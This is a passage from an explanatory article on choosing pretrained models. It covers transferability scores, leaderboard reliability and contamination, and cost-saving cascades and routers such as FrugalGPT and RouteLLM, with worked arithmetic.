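A better reply is that users don't need the whole ranking. If the top five models are within half a point of each other after fine-tuning, it hardly matters which one the score puts first. Agostinelli and colleagues also judged each score by dividing the accuracy of the model it ranked first by the accuracy of the best model. By this measure, LogME was the best score in 53% of the architecture experiments and N-LEEP in 30%. By τ_w, LogME was best in 8% and N-LEEP in 80%. So some of the instability comes from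 changes in the order of models that are about equally good.

On the benchmark used to test most of these scores, ranking the models mainly by size works better than the scores do. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined the benchmark's eleven image networks and its datasets. (SITE stands for source-independent transferability estimation, meaning scores that don't need the source data.) Most of the networks were large and small versions of two families, ResNet and DenseNet, and the largest ResNet came first on 8 of 10 datasets. The paper ranked the networks in one fixed order, based mainly on size, for every dataset, and that order averaged a τ_w of 0.91. LogME, the best of the scores it compared, averaged 0.57, and N-LEEP and H-score averaged 0.55.

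They chose the fixed order knowing which models usually won, so 0.91 overstates how well such a rule would do on new models. The test still shows that a score could do well on this benchmark without measuring how well a model suits a task. When they removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, leaving one model per family, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so any single value is rough, but the drop occurred across scores and datasets.

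LogME's language results have the same weakness. RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, had the highest accuracy on all six tasks in the table that Singh and colleagues reprint. LogME ranked the models in exactly the right order on three tasks, each with results for only four models.

Singh and colleagues also found that the size of the gap between two models' scores is a poor guide to the difference in their accuracy. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points. A user therefore can't tell from LogME whether a higher-scoring model's extra accuracy is worth twice the running cost.

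### Medical images, where the right answer also moves

Medical imaging is a natural use for these scores because labelled images are scarce. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores, including LEEP and LogME, on eight datasets. For each dataset they had twelve candidate models, all ResNet-18s trained on different images. They computed the scores on random samples with the same mix of classes, drawing five samples of each size.

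The rankings changed most on the smallest samples. The breast ultrasound dataset has 546 training images, so a 5% sample has about 27. On samples this small, LogME ranked the model trained on blood cells first in four of five draws and last in the other. LEEP, the steadiest score on small datasets, ranked it last every time. On all eight datasets, the scores agreed poorly with the ranking after fine-tuning, even when they used all the training images.

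The fine-tuned ranking was itself unstable. The blood-cell model came third, sixth or tenth on breast ultrasound, depending on the sample used to fine-tune it. Another model came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the cases. The breast test set has only 156 pictures, so an accuracy near 86% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, and a model can move several places by luck. No score could predict such a ranking well, which explains part of the low agreement.

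The choice of model hardly matters on some datasets but matters a lot on others. On blood cells, all the candidates had an AUC of at least 0.99. On skin pictures, the model trained on ImageNet got 87.4%, while the other eleven got between 76.6% and 80.9%. A user can't know beforehand which kind of dataset they have, but fine-tuning two or three quite different models would usually show it.

*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) tested three scores on surgical video. LogME's ranking of the models came closest to their ranking after fine-tuning, while the other two scores did badly. A hospital could not have known which score to trust without doing the fine-tuning runs that the score was supposed to replace.

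For the firm with twelve kinds of defect, a transferability score is much more useful for ruling out clearly unsuitable models than for picking the best one. The firm could compute LogME and a linear classifier's accuracy from the same features, repeating both on several random samples of its photographs. It should distrust any model whose rank varies widely between samples. It could then fine-tune the few models that do well on either measure, along with the model that leads on ImageNet.

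### Language models and the scale of the Hub

Predicting which model will fine-tune best is harder with large language models. Most lack the source categories that LEEP needs, and a task such as writing summaries has no short list of target labels, which both scores need. The natural shortcut is to try the models on the task before fine-tuning and choose the best. Huang, Wei and Wang (2025), in *DaMoC*, tested this with eight models of 7 to 9 billion weights on answering medical questions and summarizing bills, then fine-tuned all eight.

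The shortcut failed on both tasks. Llama 3.1 was last of the eight on the medical questions before fine-tuning and second after it. On the bills, Phi-3-small went from first to last. The published rankings before and after fine-tuning have a rank correlation of about 0.25 for the medical questions and −0.62 for the bills. The final order also depended on the fine-tuning method. Phi-3-small was first on the medical questions when Huang and colleagues adjusted all the weights, and last when they used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on instead. Only 1.7 points separated the best and worst models after full fine-tuning on that task, so some of these reversals may be chance, but the results don't support choosing the model that leads before fine-tuning.

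DaMoC reduces the compute needed for the trial run by training on a selected part of the data, shortening the texts by about half, and removing about a quarter of each model's layers. According to Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning these reduced versions identified the best model in about a twentieth of the training time. However, the method often chose the wrong model when it kept less than a tenth of the data.

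*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) also uses a short trial run, combining its results with a description of the dataset to predict the outcome of the full run. On more than 1,300 runs, its predictions were better than those from extrapolating a partly finished run. All the runs used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the method can help decide whether a dataset and its settings are worth a full run, but nobody has yet shown that it can choose between models.

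If the developer plans to use a language model without fine-tuning, the expensive part of choosing one is often labelling test examples. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first compares the candidates' answers, then has people label only the questions that best distinguish the models. Across 156 models and 23 datasets, it found the top model with up to 81.8% fewer labels than the best alternative.

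None of these methods is fast enough to search the whole Hub. At LogME's 50 seconds per model, scoring the Hub's 3.2 million models would take about five years on one machine, not counting downloads. Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLens*, predict which models will do best on a new dataset without running them. They collected 1.62 million published results for 47,000 models on 9,600 datasets, from model cards and public leaderboards, and trained a program on them to make these predictions. Its inputs are descriptions of the dataset and the models, along with each model's size and family. In tests with 609 datasets and 375 models held out of training, it ranked models better than methods that had to run every candidate.

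ModelLens learns from the scores that uploaders publish, including any that are wrong, and it mixes results from before and after fine-tuning. Like the fixed order of Singh and colleagues, it probably owes some of its success to the tendency of bigger models to win. These flaws are acceptable for narrowing three million models to a few dozen, which the developer can then run on the target data.

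## The Open LLM Leaderboard: ranking models by benchmark score

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open language models that Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025. It used the same tests for every submitted model, whereas model cards report scores from whatever tests the uploaders chose. Much like timm's tables for image models, it gave users one published score, P(m), for each of thousands of models. But a high rank was weaker evidence of accuracy on the target task, A(m), than it seemed.

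### One set of tests for every model

A team at Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard because it wanted to reproduce and compare published results, according to the company's June 2024 post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. This was nearly impossible because developers published scores without the code behind them, and usually used prompts that suited their own models. The team therefore ran the models itself, asking each one the same questions in the same order.

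Anyone could then submit a model. Hugging Face ran it on idle machines in its computing cluster, using the Evaluation Harness, testing software from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. The ranking started with four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and grew to six:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- ARC, school science questions.
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage.
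- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Winogrande, which asks which person or thing a sentence refers to.
- GSM8K, grade-school maths problems in words.

A model's average over the six decided its rank.

By June 2024 Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and the leaderboard's tests no longer distinguished the good ones from each other. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some had apparently been trained on the questions, and MMLU contained wrong answers. Version 2 of the leaderboard replaced all six tests with harder ones. MMLU-Pro has ten choices per question instead of four. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and its makers restrict access to keep them out of training data. The other four test competition maths, long reasoning puzzles, the ability to follow exact instructions, and a mixture of 23 difficult tasks called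 BIG-Bench Hard.

Hugging Face also rescaled each score before averaging, so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. In its example, model A gets 52% on a test with two options per question and 0% on a test with free-form answers, while model B gets 40% and 10%. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. But guessing gets 50% on the first test, so A's 52% becomes 4 and B's 40% counts as 0. The rescaled averages are 2 and 5, so B leads.

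*Challenging Human-Level Models* reported that the new tests and the new average moved some models by up to 59 places in the ranking, though the models had not changed. A user whose task resembled neither set of tests had no way of knowing which ranking to trust.

### Retirement, and what the Hub shows now

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard on 13 March 2025. Version 2 then covered 4,576 models (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Fourrier, who led the project, puts the total over two years at about 11,000. The maintainers thought the leaderboard was becoming obsolete as models changed. They also worried that it "could encourage people to hill climb" in irrelevant directions (retirement notice, quoted in *预训练 LLM 评估*, a Chinese survey of language-model testing). Hill climbing means repeatedly making small changes to a model and keeping those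 that raise its score.

The leaderboard's old results are still public, and Kearns used them to study what the scores measure. He applied the method psychologists use to find the abilities behind a person's test results. The main "ability" he found in the models appeared to mostly reflect their size. When a large model ranks above a small one, a developer may therefore learn little from the ranking beyond the model's size, which they already know.

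The day after the closure, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw posted a list of other groups' leaderboards for chatbots, agents and models that read images. One commenter objected that these mostly rank the big providers' models, and that small developers had therefore lost the only place to compare their own.

Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) describes a replacement of sorts, available on the Hub since February 2026. A benchmark's page on the Hub can show its own leaderboard, which collects scores from files in the models' repositories. Anyone can propose a score for any model, with a link to a paper or a log as evidence, and the Hub displays it as a community result before the model's owner has approved it. A badge marks reproducible results. The first benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

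The old leaderboard was useful because one organisation ran every test in the same way, and the new system gives that up. A model's owner can also close a proposed score and hide it, although the repository's history keeps a record. Hugging Face admits that the system won't stop developers from training on test questions. It is meant to show who tested what, how and when.

### The same questions, scored three ways

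In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, had much lower MMLU scores on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. Three widely used programs ran the same questions but decided differently what the model had answered:

- The original MMLU code compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest.
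- HELM, from Stanford, takes the model's most likely next word, whatever it is, and marks it right only if it is the correct letter.
- The Evaluation Harness, in the version Hugging Face was using, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "A", 0.1 to each of the other three letters and 0.4 to the word "Zygote". The original code marks the model right because A is more probable than the other letters, while HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "Zygote". The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether they included the subject.

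| Model | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the benchmark's original code but lost by 3.9 with the Harness. EleutherAI's contributors then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face reran all the models.

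Similar problems kept turning up. On GSM8K, version 1 treated a colon as the end of the model's answer, which penalised models that wrote out their working at length. Some models that had scored 0 for this reason did quite well on the harder maths test in version 2. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that the scoring code for that test was rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions. The average on the test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

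Even error-free benchmark code involves arbitrary decisions. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that rankings are highly sensitive to details as small as the order of the answer choices. A developer's own program will use a different prompt and a different way of reading the answer, so a model's lead of a few points on a public test may not hold there.

### Contamination

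Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. It can happen by accident, because the questions are on the web and developers train on web pages. Hugging Face found that some of the datasets people used for fine-tuning included questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A contaminated model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out, so its benchmark score rises without any improvement in its ability.

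The direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but most developers don't publish their data. The alternative is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. Researchers wrote GSM1k to test GSM8K scores this way. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reports that Mistral and Phi models scored about 10% lower on the new questions. If the two sets are equally hard, that drop comes from the models having seen the old questions or very similar ones.

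The new and public questions may not be equally hard, though. *ConStat* (2024) corrects for this by using a group of reference models. Suppose reference models that score 60% on the new questions typically score 65% on the public ones. A model that scores 60% on the new questions and 77% on the public ones then has an unexplained excess of 12 percentage points. The method also computes how likely an excess that large would be by chance.

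*ConStat* applied this to the top three models with 7 billion weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard. All three scored more than 10% higher on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC than their results on other benchmarks for the same skills suggested. The excess on GSM8K was about 7% when measured against new questions written in the same style. A user who picked the leader in that size class would have got a model noticeably worse than its score suggested.

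*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of medical language models, suggests keeping the questions secret or continually changing them as one remedy. Users then have to trust whoever holds the questions.

### Fine-tuning and merging for the score

The excess that *ConStat* measured doesn't prove that anyone trained on the test data. The study's other explanation is that thousands of models were competing and developers often chose their settings by benchmark score. This took little compute with merging, which creates a new model by arithmetic on existing weights, without any training.

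*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) gives the recipe for a merged model called supermario_v1, which combines two models that both descend from Beagle14-7B:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of each descendant, which leaves two lists of changes.
2. Set a random 30% of the changes to zero and scale up the rest to compensate.
3. Add up the two lists, multiply the sum by 0.8, and add the result to the base model's weights.

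The developer chooses both the 30% and the 0.8. Trying five values of each produces 25 models in an afternoon, and the developer can test them all on the public questions and submit the best. Its lead will be partly real and partly luck with those particular questions. Hugging Face noted in 2024 that several models at the top of the ranking had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. If a developer kept the highest-scoring model at each step, the luck could build up.

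The research firm SemiAnalysis accused the leaderboard of tricking people into building models with no real use. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, by an early contributor to the project, replied that there was some truth in this but that the charge of total uselessness went too far. That seems right. Its scores could separate strong models from weak ones, but they were much less reliable among the top few dozen, where most people choosing a model were looking.

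### What happens when you pick the top score

Luck alone can produce an impressive leader, even if no model is contaminated and the evaluation code is perfect. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each answers 500 questions, with independent errors. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points.

The scores therefore scatter around 70%, roughly in a bell curve. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the middle. The expected top score is then

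70 + 2.5 × 2.05 ≈ 75%.

Among 100 equally accurate models, the leader appears to be about five points better than a typical model. The expected top score is about 73% with 10 models and about 76.5% with 1,000. Using 2,000 questions would halve the leader's excess among 100 models to about 2.5 points.

If the leader is then tested on 500 new questions, its expected score is 70%, and the whole excess disappears. It came first because it happened to make few errors on the old questions, but its errors on the new ones are independent of those. The new score still has a standard error of 2 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

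The fresh questions give an unbiased score only if the developer doesn't also use them to choose between models. If a developer retests five equally good finalists and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.4 points too high on average, because the highest of five such scores averages 1.16 standard errors above the models' true score.

Real models differ in accuracy, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the true accuracies also follow a bell curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the testing error. The expected top score is then about 77.3%. Because skill and luck contribute equally to the spread in scores, half of the leader's lead over the 70% average is expected to be luck. Its expected true accuracy is therefore about 73.6%, which is still higher than that of most models.

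Assuming independent errors also overstates the effect of luck on most rankings. All the models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every score without changing the order. Two merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so luck is less likely to inflate the top score among 100 such merges than among 100 unrelated models. But luck can still matter because real rankings can have thousands of entries, and *Technical review of the latest changes in the OpenLLM leaderboard* criticised version 2 for doing little to account for random variation.

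### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes. A user types a question, sees the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. Since users keep asking new questions, models can't memorise the answers in advance, but this doesn't help if a developer can hide its failed attempts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a small group of providers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the top-scoring one would on average be rated about two standard errors too high. The variants surely differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have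 been real, but a rival that submitted one model didn't benefit from picking the highest of many scores.

The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's votes and questions, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. These data are valuable for training. In an experiment, a model fine-tuned with a large share of Arena data won 49.9% of its contests on a set of Arena-style questions, compared with 23.5% for one fine-tuned without any. A developer can therefore tune a model substantially to the tastes of the site's visitors, which may differ from those of the developer's own customers.

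LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for pre-release testing had been in place since March 2024, and that any provider could test several variants within the limits of its system. It promised to state this explicitly and to mark which models it had retired. It argued that the bias from selective publication "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote. It also planned to label the scores of heavily pre-tested models as provisional until enough new votes had come in.

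The operators are right that fresh votes dilute the bias. If a model enters the public ranking with 2,000 votes from private testing, those make up half of its total once it has 4,000 votes and a tenth once it has 20,000, and the bias shrinks in proportion. But news coverage focuses on the early ranking. Fresh votes also don't correct for unequal access to data, since a model that has learned the voters' preferences keeps its advantage however many votes arrive.

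A model's published rating may come from a different version than the one available to download. In April 2025 LMArena, which ranks models by human votes, said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please voters. LMArena then added the version from the Hub as a separate entry.

### Testing on your own task

In *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 Latent Space interview, Fourrier advised users to take three or four models from the leaderboard and try them on their own task. A private test set works well for this. The firm with twelve kinds of defect can use photographs from its own factory that have never been online, so no public model can have trained on them. It can also match the prompt, picture size and scoring rule to those of the finished product.

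The firm should report every result with a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true accuracy in 95% of such tests. The range extends about two standard errors either side of the score. On 500 photographs, a model that gets 88% has an interval of about 85% to 91%, and one that gets 86% has an interval of about 83% to 89%. Comparing the two models photograph by photograph is more informative than noting that their intervals overlap a lot.

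Suppose the two models are both right or both wrong on 470 of the photographs, only the first is right on 20, and only the second is right on 10. The difference is (20 − 10)/500 = 2 points, and its standard error is about √30/500, or 1.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the first model is probably better, but the firm can't rule out a tie.

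Only the 30 photographs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect that comparison. The firm can find nearly all of them before labelling anything, by running both models and keeping the photographs on which their answers differ. An expert who labels only those learns which model is more accurate on the full 500.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, extend this idea to many classifiers at once. Their method, CODA, works as follows:

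1. Run every candidate on the unlabelled examples and add up their probabilities. The label with the highest total for each example becomes a provisional answer.
2. Compare each model with the provisional answers to estimate its confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to examples of each true class. CODA gives this estimate little weight, because the majority may be wrong.
3. Compute, for each model, the probability that it is the most accurate.
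4. For every unlabelled example, work out how much its true label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Ask a person to label the example with the largest reduction.
5. Update the confusion matrices with the answer and go back to step 3.

If a model mistakes a labelled crack for a scratch, CODA lowers its estimate of that model's accuracy on all cracks, including the unlabelled ones. Simpler methods use the label only to assess the model on that one example.

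Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 model-selection tasks with images and text. It found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels on more than half of the tasks, and fewer than 100 on more than 80%. It beat the previous best method on 18 of the 26 tasks and reduced the number of labels needed by more than 70%. The tests covered only classification, judged by accuracy. Durmazkeser and colleagues' method does a similar job for open-ended language tasks.

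A method of this kind doesn't measure the chosen model's accuracy well, because it picks examples on which the candidates disagree, and those are harder than usual. To estimate accuracy, the firm should label a separate random sample and run only the chosen model on it. If the model scores 90% on 300 photographs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 points either side. This score isn't inflated like the one in the 100-model example, because the firm didn't use these photographs to choose the model.

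## FrugalGPT and RouteLLM: using several models of different cost together

A developer who uses only one model pays its price for every request, including the easy ones. Cheap models answer many requests correctly, so using two or more models together can cost much less than using the best one alone and be almost as accurate. A cascade tries a cheap model first and sends the requests it seems unable to answer well to a more expensive one. A router picks one model for each request before running any of them.

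In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 42 language models on 8,400 questions and called a question easy if at least 20 models got it right and hard if at most four did. On the easy questions, GPT-5 scored 95.1% and cost $5.68 per thousand questions. MIRT-BERT, a router that evidently chose mostly cheap models, scored 95.9% and cost $0.10. Cheap models were bound to do well on questions that so many models got right, but GPT-5 did no better. On the hard questions, GPT-5 scored 27.5% and MIRT-BERT 7.1%.

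A pool of models can also be more accurate than its best member, because models make different mistakes. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was wrong and the cheaper GPT-3 was right on 13% of the questions in a reading-comprehension test. To benefit from this, a developer needs a way to tell which answer to trust.

### What models cost in 2026

List prices vary widely even among one company's models. In mid-2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5, $25 for Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and $50 for its most expensive model, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on a Chinese financial news site. The article also cites research by the bank UBS that found about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending. One of the main methods was sending simple tasks to cheaper models.

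Open models are often cheaper still. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's fall report lists GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 at $50. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of web-page design. But on a science test, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, so developers may still need an expensive model for very hard requests.

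OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open models handled 78% of the tokens on the service in the week of 23 November, but closed models account for nearly three quarters of the spending. These shares imply that a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much on average as one from an open model.

The cost gap per task is usually smaller than the gap in list prices, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. On the software-engineering test DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Fable 5 therefore cost 3.4 times as much per task, although its list price is 11 times that of the slightly older GLM-5.2. Sometimes the model with the lower list price costs more per task. The design company ZURB reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 had the same Intelligence Index score as the closed GPT-5.6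 Luna but cost about $0.37 per task, compared with $0.21 for Luna. GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 tokens per task, three times as many as another closed model with a slightly higher score.

A developer should therefore measure C(m) on a sample of real requests instead of reading it off a price list.

### FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023

FrugalGPT is history as far as its models go. GPT-4 was new at the time, and it charged 150 times as much for input as GPT-J, the cheapest of the 12 models that Chen and colleagues used. The method works the same way with any models:

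1. Send the request to the first model in the list, usually a cheap one.
2. Run a scoring program that reads the request and the answer and gives the answer a reliability score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above that model's threshold, return the answer to the user.
4. Otherwise, send the request to the next model and repeat. If the request reaches the last model, return its answer.

The scoring program was DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any in the pool. Chen and colleagues trained it on examples with known answers to predict whether a given answer was correct. They searched for the list of three models and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy without exceeding a set average cost per request. The search skipped lists of models that rarely disagreed, since a second model that gives the same answers as the first raises the cost without improving accuracy.

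One task was to read news headlines about gold and say whether the price was going up, going down or staying the same, or whether the headline gave no indication. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the search produced a cascade that tried GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise the headline went to J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37, and then to GPT-4 if that score was also too low. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and its accuracy was 1.5% higher.

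The cascade matched the accuracy of the best single model at 98% lower cost on the headlines, 73% lower on a test about legal rulings and 59% lower on reading comprehension. The well-known 98% figure comes from a narrow task with four possible answers and thousands of labelled examples. Chen and colleagues warn that the training examples have to resemble the requests the cascade will receive. They also found cases where all three models gave the same answer, but the scoring program rejected it from the first two, so the user paid for all three.

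### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 per request and a dear one costs 5. The cascade accepts the cheap model's answer 70% of the time. Every request pays for the cheap model, and 30% also pay for the dear one, so the mean cost is

0.1 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.6.

Suppose 95% of the accepted answers are correct, and the dear model gets 80% of the remaining requests right. The cascade's accuracy is then

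0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5%.

The expensive model alone would get 96% of the first group right and 80% of the second, or 91.2% overall. The cascade cuts the cost by 68% and loses 0.7 points of accuracy. Over 1,000 requests, it saves 3,400 and makes seven more errors, which is a saving of about 486 per extra error. The cascade is worth using unless an extra error costs the developer more than the price of about 97 requests to the expensive model. It is clearly worth using for a chatbot that recommends films, but perhaps not for a program that reads medical scans.

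The result depends heavily on the acceptance score. In the example, the score accepts exactly the 70% of requests that are easy. The table compares scores of different quality, assuming the cheap model would get 40% of the hard requests right.

| Arrangement | Mean cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dear model alone | 5.00 | 91.2% |
| Cascade that accepts only the easy requests | 1.60 | 90.5% |
| Cascade that also accepts a tenth of the hard ones | 1.45 | 89.3% |
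| Cascade that accepts 70% at random | 1.60 | 82.3% |
| Cheap model alone | 0.10 | 78.5% |

When the score starts sending hard requests to the cheaper model, the bill goes down, and a team that tracks costs but doesn't check answers would mistake this for an improvement.

Raising the threshold sends more requests to the expensive model, which costs more and usually lets fewer errors through. The savings also depend on the price ratio. With a cheap model priced at 0.1, the cascade costs less than the expensive model alone if it accepts more than 2% of the cheap model's answers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts one open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of the price. At that ratio the cheap model would cost 1.5, and the cascade would have to accept more than 30% of its answers to save anything. If it accepted 70%, the cascade would cost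 3.0, which is 40% less than using the expensive model alone.

Cascades suit programming tasks because a developer can often check an answer by running tests. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 fails 31% of tasks. If the developer could identify all of these and pass them to Fable 5, the mean cost would be 3.99 + 0.31 × 13.41 = $8.15 per task, 39% less than using Fable 5 for everything. Together, the models would solve at least 70% of the tasks, and more if they fail on different ones. The true cost would probably be somewhat higher, since the tasks that GLM-5.3 fails are likely to be expensive for Fable 5 too.

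The firm with twelve kinds of defect could use a cascade of image networks. By timm's figures, resnet18 takes 0.10 milliseconds per picture and resnetaa101d takes 0.54, which is over a limit of 0.5 milliseconds. If resnet18 handled 70% of the photographs and passed the rest to resnetaa101d, the average would be 0.26 milliseconds, so the firm could use the slower model and stay within the limit on average. Resnet18's own confidence could serve as the acceptance score if the firm has checked its calibration. A human inspector could be the last stage.

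### RouteLLM, a router from 2024

A cascade makes some users wait for two or three answers in a row. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by choosing between a strong and a weak model before running either. Its router, now also outdated, estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a request. If that probability is at least α, a threshold the developer sets, the request goes to the strong model. Otherwise it goes to the weak one, so a higher α saves more money.

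Ong and colleagues trained the router on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Any given pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the votes, too few to learn from, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by rating and treated the top two as "strong" and the third as "weak". They also had GPT-4 judge about 120,000 more pairs of answers, which cost around $700.

In RouteLLM's main tests, the strong model was GPT-4, at $24.70 per million tokens, and the weak one was Mixtral 8x7B, at $0.24. For each test, the table shows how many requests the best router had to send to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models.

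| Test | Sent to GPT-4 by the best router | Sent to GPT-4 by random choice | Score reached | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 13.4% | 49.0% | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 35.4% | 50.1% | 75 | 81 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 33.6% | 50.0% | 75 | 86 |

Ong and colleagues report that, compared with choosing between the models at random, their router gives cost savings of 3.66 times on MT Bench, 1.41 on MMLU and 1.49 on GSM8K. The MT Bench setting costs about seven times less than using GPT-4 alone, because nearly seven requests in eight go to a model that is almost free. But the losses on the other two tests are large, with the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, falling from 86 to 75.

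The router also did badly on requests unlike its training data. When trained only on Chatbot Arena votes, it did about as well as random choice on MMLU and slightly worse on GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 MMLU-type questions, less than 2% of the training data, was enough to produce the MMLU result in the table. A modest number of labelled requests from the actual task can apparently improve a router a lot.

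In the worked example, a router that sent the same 70% of requests to the cheap model would cost 1.57 per request instead of the cascade's 1.6. The difference is small because the cheap model costs so little. The cascade has the advantage of evaluating an actual answer, whereas the router has to choose a model based on the request alone.

### Learned routers against simple baselines

RouterBench (2024) was an early attempt to compare routers on recorded answers from a fixed set of models. Later benchmarks use more models and test whether a router beats the best single model and whether a complicated router beats a simple one.

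In *RouterArena*, 12 routers answered the same 8,400 questions. The table shows six of them.

| Router | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (routes between OpenAI's own models) | 74.0% | $14.02 | 27.5% |
| Azure-Router | 68.1% | $0.54 | 17.9% |
| NotDiamond | 68.0% | $9.34 | 15.1% |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | $0.15 | 7.1% |
| KNN | 58.7% | $4.27 | 4.5% |
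| RouterDC | 32.0% | $0.07 | 2.2% |

Each router had its own pool of models, so the results depend partly on the pools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 67.7% on the questions, and only three of the 12 routers did better, two of them by less than half a point. CARROT and vLLM-SR cost about 35% less than the best model in their own pools and lost less than 2% in accuracy. NIRT-BERT cost 3.8 times as much as the best model in its pool and only matched its accuracy.

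*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave most of its routers the same pool of models to make the test fairer. With 13 large models on ten difficult datasets, the best router, Avengers-Pro, was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model at the time. It could also match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Avengers-Pro groups similar requests and learns which models do well on each group.

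Several of the other methods did no better than GPT-5. FrugalGPT's cascade, which had saved 98% on gold headlines, was among those that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it used its own pool of models, which Li and colleagues couldn't change.

The simplest learned router is k-nearest-neighbour, or kNN. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and kNN had the best or second-best score on all five. The top five methods were on average only 0.22 percentage points apart. A developer who wants a router can reasonably start with kNN. (The KNN router in the *RouterArena* table did poorly, but it had learned from RouterBench's older models and questions.)

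### The gap to a perfect router

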